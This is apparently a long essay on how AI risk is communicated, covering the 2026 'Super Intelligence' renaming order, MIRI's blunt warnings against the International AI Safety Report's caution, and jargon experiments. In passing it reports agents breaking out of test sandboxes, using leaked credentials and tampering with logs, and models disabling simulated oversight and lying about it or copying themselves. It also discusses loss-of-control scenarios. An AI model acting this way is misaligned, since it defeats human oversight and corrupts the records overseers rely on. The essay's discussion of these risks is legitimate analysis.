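Trump announced the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found that news outlets had transcribed parts of the speech differently and relied on the wording that matched. Trump said that US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would switch to a "much more accurate term", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In the same speech he promised to encourage the technology and rejected international control of it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, reproduces a White House account's version, which rejects a "globalist scheme of control" for AI and renames it in passing in the same sentence.

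Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

The order followed on 29 September, under the title *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting. The order sets no date for agencies to switch and does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants.

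The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives defined by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The law firm Wiley concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies the law covers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

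Few systems that meet the official definition come anywhere near the research one.

| System | Superintelligence in research? | Super Intelligence in the order? |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No, because it is superhuman only at Go | Yes |
| AI that matches people at every mental task | No | Yes |
| AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything | Yes | Yes, if people defined its objectives |

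The condition in the last row comes from the legal definition. Its wording fits badly with the machine MIRI fears most, one that pursues goals nobody gave it, though a lawyer would probably argue that a system built for human purposes qualifies whatever it later does.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The order defends the new name on the grounds that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when researchers coined the old one, and that frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. Giella reports that Trump made the same case on 4 December, saying "It's not artificial, it's super".

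Trump has a point about "artificial", which can mean either man-made, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial leather. The argument about capability is weaker, because it concerns the most advanced systems, while the order renames all AI. A spam filter from 2010 has not gained any ability that would justify "super". Trump went on to say that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". This worry makes sense for very powerful machines, but hardly for the other systems the order covers.

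In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) interprets the label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change how people talk about AI. If so, the name comes close to glosslighting, although the administration does publish its definition, because it suggests extraordinary ability while the legal text doesn't commit the government to that claim.

In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026), by contrast, thinks the shared language around AI already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and far too little on artifice. The order removes "artificial", the one word that referred to artifice.

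Amber Sinha (2026) objects to both names in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, published the day before the order. Sinha traces "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal. John McCarthy, one of its writers, chose the term largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, the dominant approach of the time. Marvin Minsky, a co-writer, later called "intelligence" a "suitcase word" because people use it for many unrelated mental processes. Sinha thinks that the things people call AI share no essence and are linked only by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. On this view, adding "super" broadens a term that already covered too much.

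Sinha goes further and says that such terms "actively distort our cognitive understanding", misdirect public concern and derail law and policy. Hou and colleagues' results on humanlike wording give some reason to doubt this, though they did not test the word "superintelligence" separately. The order doesn't fit the claim about law well. It changed the name completely, but the legal definition stayed the same because the statute describes what a system does and would work equally well under any label. Sinha's worry applies better to Congress's coming decision on whether to write the new name into the law.

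Sinha's other example is an incident in which AI agents on a test run got past their barriers, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with logs. Reports used the phrases "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts", which Sinha considers anthropomorphic drama. But the agents' actions are alarming even when described plainly.

### Two vocabularies at once

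News organisations first treated the name as a quotation. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026), the Axios report on the UN speech, kept it in quotation marks. A week later, the Fox Business headline *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) also put the full name in quotation marks, but went on to mention an "SI accord" as though "SI" were an ordinary abbreviation.

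Spelling does not reliably distinguish the two meanings. Giella writes that the technology industry usually spells "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. But the same article uses the one-word spelling in its headline and when describing the term the order tells agencies to adopt. The difference is also inaudible in speech, such as on the radio.

Officials are no more consistent. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that from 2027 Congress would say "SI" only about a frontier language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it. That usage is nearer to the research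 meaning, but it includes models that fall short of that bar.

For lawyers this is mostly a matter of keeping track of terms. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) advises organisations to expect two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. For everyone else the risk is misunderstanding what officials mean. On 13 November, with every flight in the United States grounded, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, about suggestions that an AI-related error was to blame. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) records his reply: "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix thought Mullin might almost have been joking. But anyone who knew only the research meaning and heard that officials could not rule out an "SI-related error" would have imagined something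 far worse than faulty software.

### A ban on superintelligence, read both ways

In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If "superintelligence" has its research meaning, the ban would stop anyone from building a machine that far surpasses people but would still allow chatbots and film recommendations. In the official sense, it would outlaw every AI system in the country. A careful reader could rule out the official sense, because nobody who wanted to ban all AI would also ask for a pause on advanced AI. Someone who saw only a headline about the ban would not have that clue.

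Other sentences change just as much.

| Sentence | Research meaning | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: if researchers build superintelligent AI with roughly current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction" | A warning about a future machine | A warning about software that millions of people already use |
| State Department: its Pax Silica agreement is a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" | Diplomats are helping to create a superhuman machine | Diplomats are strengthening the supply chain for AI |
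| Narayanan and Kapoor's subtitle: "An alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence" | AI may never become superintelligent | AI may never become AI |

Using "superintelligence" to mean all AI could make people either less or more worried. Someone might dismiss Sanders's proposal as a ban on spam filters, or decide that warnings about superintelligence were false because spam filters are harmless. Someone else might begin to fear ordinary software. The Truth Social vote cannot show which reaction is more common, because it recorded only which name people liked, not what they thought it meant.

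The same ambiguity affects opinion polls. If support for "banning superintelligence" fell between a poll in August 2026 and one in December, people might have become less worried, or some of them might have started to hear the question as a proposal to ban all AI. Pollsters, and journalists reporting on Sanders, can avoid the problem by replacing "superintelligence" with "AI that would far surpass humans at nearly every mental task".

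## A blunt book and a cautious report

Writers who mean the same thing by "superintelligence" can still sound very different when they describe its dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares made a flat prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some experts take a closely related danger seriously and others consider it implausible. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired that report, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

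Bengio and colleagues call the danger *loss of control*, meaning that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control could in principle leave everyone alive, so the two works don't address exactly the same question. But both cover the case in which AI escapes human control and humanity dies out.

### The two wordings side by side

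Yudkowsky and Soares state their thesis in one long sentence, which *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes in full. The table compares parts of that sentence and two other lines from their book with the closest statements by Bengio and colleagues.

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen? | "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | "outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" |
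| On what condition? | Someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" | An AI system is able to undermine human control, tends to do so, and runs somewhere that gives it the chance |
| How sure are they? | "We do not mean that as hyperbole" | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" |
| Can engineers align such a system? | "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill" | "unclear whether existing research directions aiming to target misalignment will suffice" |
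| What should governments do? | Shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence | No recommendation |

The book's thesis is conditional on someone building superintelligence with methods like today's. Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction in that case at 95%, and the chance that anyone builds such a system at 40%. That reader's estimate of the chance of extinction by this route is then 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect somebody to build it eventually if nothing changes, but they propose an international treaty because they think governments can still prevent it.

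They also say in their introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", that the date of superintelligence and the exact course of events are hard to predict, but the final outcome is easy to predict. A beginner playing a chess champion similarly cannot predict the moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Kraus doubts that the outcome is an easy call, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people do before the first superhuman system exists. Kraus thinks the book settles none of these questions.

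### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

MIRI explained its approach in a communications strategy published in 2024. Its goal was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and several people had advised it to be more diplomatic. MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring this advice. Many other organisations were already seeking compromises, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a weaker message, so MIRI saw a need for someone to speak candidly. It also believed that audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Its most important reason was probably its belief that only the full message would persuade governments to accept something as drastic as a worldwide halt.

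The second and third reasons are predictions about audiences, and MIRI offered no measurements to support them. It admitted that it could not easily tell how well its articles, podcasts and interviews were working, and that it was very likely making some mistakes.

The strategy also planned both a short, powerful book for the public and an online reference for "the nuance and complexity that we will need to refrain from including" in the book. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that the book covers the whole core argument, while the web pages answer common questions and give background that wasn't essential to it. Someone who reads only the book therefore gets the complete case but not all the replies to objections.

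A former English teacher who signs as Mitch described the rules for MIRI's writers in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. The writers avoid euphemisms and try to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. They don't knowingly use weak arguments, and they don't ask for more than they want in the hope of a compromise. They also label their conjectures and express their uncertainty. Under these rules, a writer who believed the risk was 20% would have to say so and couldn't round it up to make an impression.

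Mitch doesn't fully follow the rule about conjectures. To explain why MIRI is "barely in the persuasion business at all", the post lists three statements: water flows downhill, a large enough pile of enriched uranium will go critical, and powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Nobody disputes the first two, but the third is what the argument is about, and Mitch doesn't mark it as a conjecture. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk complains about a similar comparison with physics in the book, which implies that the prediction is as certain as a natural law.

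MIRI's writers also worry that people used to advertising will assume any lively sentence is an exaggeration. This may be why Yudkowsky and Soares keep insisting they mean what they write. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes one such line, "We wish we were exaggerating." Insisting can also backfire. *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the website I'd Rather Be Writing, quotes the line about hyperbole as an example of the absolute statements, which the reviewer found a little off-putting in an otherwise enjoyable book.

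### Soares's evidence from endorsements

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that many people who understand the dangers are hiding what they believe, especially in Washington. He writes that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites them to treat it as shameful. He describes urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity.

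Soares's main evidence came from people whom he and Yudkowsky asked to endorse their book before it was published.

| People they approached | Response, according to Soares |
|---|---|
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People with a slight personal connection to them, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Most gave a solid endorsement |
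| Famous people who received an unexpected email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | A whole group said they don't really endorse books, though many of these offered interviews |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some praised the book in private |

Soares acknowledges that this evidence is "filtered in some ways and not in others". He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of all their requests, but it soon became chaotic, so nobody can work out an overall success rate. The result is clearest for national security professionals because Soares gives the total. Five of the seven gave strong praise, but even if the seven had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 29% and 96%. The people who work in AI mostly stayed silent, though many of them could have judged the technical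 claims.

People can also praise a book without agreeing with its thesis. Soares reports that the mildest reactions from people he was slightly connected to amounted to "yep, this sure is an important issue that people should be discussing". Someone could think that and still consider extinction unlikely. The endorsements show that bluntness did not put these people off, but we can't tell whether a more cautious version would have impressed them less, because nobody received one.

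### The failed California bill

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that Soares says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were helping to draft it, Soares advised them to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to propose regulation strong enough to prevent it. The legislature instead weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

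One of the friends concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who warned that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Both men were treating AI as an ordinary industry. Soares added that a bill requiring annual reports about something that might kill everyone looks "fishy". He admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the episode could not show which of them was right.

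In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a critic argued that a stricter bill would have been even less likely to pass, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares recalled that he had also expected his version to be less likely to pass, but to have a better effect on public debate, though he said hindsight might be colouring his memory. They were partly judging the bill by different outcomes, since a bill can teach people something even if it fails, and one that passes can leave them thinking that annual reports are an adequate response.

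The critic also suggested that politicians had grown more interested in AI risk because AI had become more capable. If so, a blunt message would have been received better in 2025 than in 2023 whether or not bluntness helped. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in 2023, and that blunt advocates had helped change opinion since then. The friend who worked on SB 1047 later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept, but still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder.

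Another commenter, who had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, had once hoped to recruit people through milder concerns and persuade them to worry about extinction later. PauseAI's material got no response from a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, and its campaigns on copyright attracted little attention. This is some evidence against the idea that milder messages recruit more people. But PauseAI did not send the same Facebook group a message about extinction, which might have done no better.

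### Plain content and arrogant tone

Soares's advice concerns what people say, and his test is whether they have named the real problem. He accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can annoy people and provoke a backlash. A speaker can be courageous in his sense and still tell a senator that "you don't have to agree with me", state the danger as they see it, and offer to cooperate on other matters.

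Whether a statement is evasive therefore depends on what the speaker believes. Soares objects when someone who considers the danger substantial says that even a very small chance of catastrophe deserves attention, but the same statement would be candid from someone who thinks the chance is very small. One commenter agreed with this advice but does not believe the book's title. The commenter suggested that people find a claim they do believe, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it, and state it without embarrassment.

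Another commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or doesn't know how many people disagree, and they may feel less free to ask for reasons. The commenter recommends stating concerns plainly while indicating which are easier to accept. For instance, it is easier to persuade someone that AI matters enormously than that an AI might want to take what people have. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He does consider it obvious that companies are trying to build machine superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. He thinks people lose sight of this when they argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90%.

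For some people, the choice between those figures changes what they can honestly recommend. One participant who took the 25% view said that many ways of halting AI could make the world much worse, so they could not simply tell officials that the situation was ridiculous and should stop. They compared doing so to the way Iranian leftists confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

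Soares's distinction between content and tone is harder to apply to confidence. The probability a speaker gives is part of the content, but listeners often react to a very high one as if it were a matter of tone. Quirk, for example, calls the confidence in the book's opening smug. Yudkowsky and Soares could remove every impatient phrase from the book and still annoy readers who think nobody should be so sure.

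### Speaking for oneself or for the field

In the comments on *Communications in Hard Mode*, a participant named Seth urged MIRI to tell the public about the range of expert estimates. Instead of "if we build it we all die", MIRI could say that "some experts think 99%, others think 1%", and that people collectively don't know. Seth thought this would be more credible than one organisation's opinion, and that a roughly 50% chance would alarm people enough. Seth later conceded that some people might accept those odds and "roll the dice".

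A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI speaks for itself, as one of many voices policymakers hear, and has never claimed to represent a scientific consensus. The employee also thought it would be dishonest for MIRI's leaders to say "we're really not sure" when they are sure. Seth replied that reporting other people's opinions accurately is just as honest as reporting one's own, and that MIRI could mention the disagreement without claiming to speak for everyone. The employee had no objection to citing experts who consider the risk lower, and said that drafts then in progress already did so. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how much prominence MIRI should give its own near-certainty.

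A range alone would not tell readers much. If five experts say 1% and five say 99%, the average is 50%. If nine say 1% and one says 99%, the range is the same but the average is 10.8%. An honest summary needs to show roughly how many people hold each view and how the writer chose those people.

Some of MIRI's allies would soften the claim only slightly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees with the title. He thinks building superintelligence under present conditions is highly unwise, but he doesn't join the call for an immediate ban. He wants governments to build the capacity to agree on a treaty and enforce it, in case they need one. A commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode* questioned the word "everyone" instead. Even if a misaligned superintelligence with alien goals took over completely, the commenter saw only a 25–50%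 chance that "we all die" would describe the result well, partly because such an AI might spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping people alive.

Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, looks at the dispute from the moderate side. When he was awarding grants, he asked MIRI what it offered that other AI safety groups did not, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and guesses that MIRI puts it around 95–99%. He believes both camps are sincere and don't want to adjust their message for publicity. Yet "both sides, coincidentally, think that their message is better PR". Moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI expects the public to be tired of carefully tested phrases. The coincidence is a reason to distrust both predictions, since people like to believe that the way they already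 want to speak is also the way that works.

### How the International AI Safety Report words its caution

Bengio and colleagues could hardly have written like Yudkowsky and Soares, because they were summarising research on behalf of people who disagree. Their senior advisers included Hinton, who has warned that chatbots may resist shutdown, and Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was in the writing group. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

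The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is mainly for policymakers, who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report therefore tries to show which evidence exists and which is missing, and recommends no particular policy.

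The report defines loss of control in two slightly different ways. The chapter on the subject says regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", while the executive summary says there must be "no clear path to regaining control". If the only known way to stop a runaway system were to shut down a country's power grid for a month, the case would probably meet the chapter's definition but not the summary's. The chapter also excludes cases in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any AI undermining it.

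Bengio and colleagues carefully describe the conditions behind alarming test results. They report that models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but add that researchers had told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs". They also say that the files one model copied to a new server were "represented to it as its own". Harari told his TaskRabbit story without giving readers this kind of information.

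The report also specifies what researchers don't know, which tells readers more than repeating "may" and "could" would. It says researchers lack detailed accounts of how a loss of control might unfold and estimates of how uncertain the relevant forecasts are. They also can't say how capable a model must be before governments should require safeguards, or how separate abilities might combine. The report finds too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour of today's systems would develop into a loss of control.

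Their account of expert disagreement is less informative. They write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences could be. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. But they don't say what probabilities experts give or how many hold each view, so "some experts" could mean a tenth of the field or half of it.

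Policymakers who read only the executive summary will learn even less. Its paragraph on loss of control mentions neither extinction nor the disagreement among experts, though both appear at the start of the chapter. Bengio and colleagues leave the most severe outcome to a chapter that many readers of the summary won't reach, much as the book leaves nuance to a website.

The summary is quite definite on one point: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". This describes the systems covered by research published before December 2025. The report also says that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate it would more than triple in a year, so quotations of the sentence need a date.

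### Questions of honesty and questions of effect

Part of this dispute is about honesty, which no survey can resolve. By the simplest standard, writers are honest if they express as much confidence as they have. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be wrong to add "probably" if they are nearly certain, and Alexander would be wrong to adopt their title. An adviser who mainly fears superintelligence would be wrong to imply that bioweapons are the main concern. A stricter standard also requires that a text not leave readers with a false impression of anything important, including how many informed people disagree. Seth was appealing to something like this standard, and it applies equally to a summary that leaves out extinction.

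People can be sincere and still overconfident, so whether near-certainty is justified is a separate question. Answering it requires evidence about AI, which neither the author's sincerity nor the reader's reaction provides. Kraus calls near-certainty premature, and thinks it equally premature for sceptics to declare victory.

The remaining claims are predictions about audiences. Survey experiments can test them, as they have tested hedged wording on other subjects. MIRI predicts that people notice when someone is holding back, and Seth predicts that near-certainty makes a writer less credible. Each could be right about different readers. The results would also depend on the outcome measured, since a version of the book could increase support for a treaty but leave readers unaware that experts disagree.

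If the result favoured hedging, not every writer would have the same options. Yudkowsky and Soares could honestly add a page about who disagrees with them and why, but they could not honestly claim to be unsure.

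## Plain words and technical words: experiments on simplification

People disagree about how blunt an AI warning should be, but they mostly agree that it should avoid jargon. Like MIRI, PauseAI refuses to hide how worried it is, and its *Communication Strategy* tells supporters to use simple language. PauseAI says that too much jargon can make people lose interest, and that many of the people it wants to reach are not native English speakers. Other AI risk communicators allow a technical term if a short definition follows immediately.

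This advice is about individual words, but a text in plain words can still leave out something readers need. PauseAI suggests telling people that AI models are "digital brains". Everyone knows both words, but readers can't tell from the phrase how a model resembles a brain.

### Three ways to simplify a sentence

A writer can replace a technical word with a familiar one, leave out a step of the argument or leave out a qualification. The table shows the result of each change to a sentence based on MIRI's argument about training: "A misaligned model may pass its pre-deployment evaluations, because training rewards the behaviour that developers can see and doesn't reveal which goal produced it."

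| Change | Result | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace technical words | "An AI with the wrong goal may pass the tests that its developers run before release, because training rewards the behaviour that developers can see and doesn't reveal which goal produced it." | Fairly little, though some people also call a model misaligned when it has no goals of its own |
| Leave out a step | "A misaligned model may pass its pre-deployment evaluations." | The reason |
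| Leave out a qualification | "A misaligned model will pass its pre-deployment evaluations, because training rewards the behaviour that developers can see and doesn't reveal which goal produced it." | The possibility that the tests catch the problem, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra |

Someone who reads the version without the reason can repeat the claim but can't use it to work out, for example, whether it would help if a company kept a promise to run twice as many tests. A reader who knew the reason could see that more tests of the same kind would still measure only visible behaviour.

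A writer who makes all three changes gets "An AI with the wrong goal will pass its tests." That sentence is easy to read, but it is false and doesn't explain why the AI would pass.

Technical words are also harder to replace when they look familiar. *The dangers of hidden jargon in communicating science* (2017), a commentary from the American public radio station WAMC, calls such words "hidden jargon" and warns that they give listeners a false sense of understanding. Sometimes even the expert doesn't notice that a word has a special meaning. "Alignment", "agency" and "takeoff" are everyday words, so a reader may not look for a definition and a writer may not think to give one.

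### Whether definitions undo the harm

Most experiments on jargon have used words that readers could see were technical. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, asked 650 US adults to read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. They randomly assigned people to versions with ten technical terms per paragraph or versions with plainer substitutes. Half the participants could also move the mouse over underlined terms to see definitions, which used the same words as the plain version.

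After each paragraph, participants rated how easy it felt to read, known as *processing fluency*, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 for the jargon versions and 5.27 for the plain ones. This difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is between medium and large by the usual rule of thumb. Offering definitions made no detectable difference to fluency.

This result counts against relying on definitions, but the experiment didn't quite test the usual advice, which is to put a definition right after the term. Its definitions stayed hidden unless a reader looked for them. One of the statements that participants rated was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition cannot make a new term familiar. Bullock and colleagues also didn't measure comprehension, so the definitions could have helped people understand the paragraphs without making the text feel easier. Access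 to definitions did change how strongly people supported the technologies, by 0.22 points.

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, a companion paper led by Hillary Shulman, reports further answers from the same 650 people, so neither paper independently confirms the other. According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), those who had read jargon said they were less interested in science, less good at it and less qualified to discuss it. Shulman's explanation is that difficult words signal to people "that they don't belong", and that defining the words comes too late to change this.

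The university also gives a pair of sentences from the paragraphs on surgical robots. The technical version attributes the system's success to "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", and the plain version attributes it to programming that makes the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky". Motion scaling means turning a surgeon's large hand movements into smaller movements of the instrument. The plain sentence reports only the benefit, so the simplification removed a small step of the explanation even though the experiment was about replacing words.

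### From difficult reading to disbelief

Bullock and colleagues argue that difficult reading makes people resist a message, and that this resistance makes them see the technology as riskier. They estimated the size of this indirect effect by multiplying three links:

0.73 (plain wording on fluency) × −0.30 (fluency on resistance) × 0.51 (resistance on perceived risk) = −0.11

By this route, plain wording lowered perceived risk slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only the first link comes from random assignment. People who found the text easy may have differed in other ways from people who found it hard, so the later links may not be causal, as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge.

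Jargon made these technologies seem slightly more dangerous, so it might help a campaigner against advanced AI. But people may react differently to jargon in a warning than in a description of a new technology. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested warnings on 393 people in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Each person read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, in a version with 20 technical terms or a plainer one.

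Jargon lowered fluency by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for floods, and had no detectable effect for COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock conclude that people will work through difficult language when a subject is urgent. If so, readers alarmed by the news of September 2026 might have tolerated terms that would normally put them off. But by late March 2020 people had heard a lot of COVID-19 vocabulary on the news, so those terms may just have been more familiar. The difference between the COVID-19 and flood results could also be due to chance.

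Shulman and Bullock say that jargon reduced persuasion for the two less urgent subjects, but their estimates for credibility are more mixed. Among people who found the text equally easy to read, those who read jargon rated the message 0.35 points more credible. The added reading difficulty lowered credibility by 0.16 points for floods and 0.22 for emergency policy. On balance, the jargon versions were rated 0.19 and 0.13 points more credible. These net figures have no published margin of error, so they don't show that jargon helps, but they give little reason to think it made the warnings less credible.

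### The easiness effect

Plain writing may also make readers too sure of themselves. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reported two experiments in which laypeople found easy scientific arguments more persuasive than difficult ones. They were also more confident in their own judgement after reading the easy arguments, and less inclined to turn to an expert. Psychologists call this the *easiness effect*.

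Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, looked for the effect on a subject on which people already held firm views. Their participants were 43 students at German universities who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read two texts that supported this belief and two that attributed climate change to natural causes, such as changes in solar activity. In each pair, one text had many technical terms and abbreviations in its supporting argument, and the other used everyday words instead. The main claim was easy to understand in all four texts, so the experiment came close to isolating the effect of replacing words.

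| Average answer (1–7) | Fits reader's belief, easy | Fits reader's belief, difficult | Conflicts with belief, easy | Conflicts with belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

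When a text fitted the students' beliefs, easy wording raised their confidence by about a point and lowered their wish to consult an expert by about as much. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the result about experts.) When a text conflicted with their beliefs, easy wording had no detectable effect, though 43 people are too few to rule out a small one. If people respond to texts about AI risk in the same way, wording a warning plainly would make people who already fear AI more confident but have little effect on sceptics, and the reverse would hold for a reassurance.

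In a pilot study, other students rated the easy texts between 1.6 and 2.7 standard deviations more comprehensible than the difficult ones. A journalist who replaces two or three terms in an article about alignment is making a much smaller change.

*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Scharrer's team gave 73 Germans real articles about medical findings, two from publications for experts and two from the popular press, including the tabloid Bild. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Using real articles makes the result more relevant to newspapers but harder to interpret. A tabloid writer may replace terms, cut steps and drop qualifications in the same paragraph, and the experiment cannot show which of these made readers more confident.

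Scharrer's team did not want journalists to write less clearly. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes their paper as calling efforts to inform people about science that affects their lives "an important endeavour". Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* doubts the finding because the sample was small, the effect was moderate and many results in psychology have failed to replicate.

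### Conflicting results in 2025

In the largest of these tests, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon. They did not find the easiness effect or its harms, though plain wording did make the text's author seem more honest and well-meaning. This was a conceptual replication, which tests an old idea with new materials, so the choice of text may explain the different result. But with so many participants, they were unlikely to miss effects as large as those in the climate experiment.

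In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) did find part of the effect. They showed 179 students four animated summaries of psychology papers, each about two minutes long. One group heard the papers' scientific abstracts and the other heard plain-language summaries. On seven-point scales, the plain versions scored higher for credibility (5.16 against 4.56) and for viewers' confidence that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). Viewers of the plain versions were not clearly more ready to decide without further information (3.14 against 2.92).

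All these confidence scores are below 4, the middle of the scale. The typical student who watched a plain summary still doubted that they could judge the study, let alone act on it without help. The plain summaries also left out statistical methods that the abstracts mentioned, so the students may have reacted to missing detail as well as to easier words.

Greater confidence can be justified, because someone who has understood an argument should feel better able to judge it than someone who hasn't. Scharrer and colleagues would answer that both versions of their texts dealt with the same complex subject, and that judging it reliably takes expertise however clearly it is explained. Researchers could test this by giving people sound and flawed arguments in both plain and technical wording. If plain wording helped readers tell the sound arguments from the flawed ones, some of their extra confidence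 would be justified.

Advice to consult an expert is also less useful for AI risk than for blood pressure. Hinton and Mitchell would give very different answers about whether advanced AI will resist shutdown.

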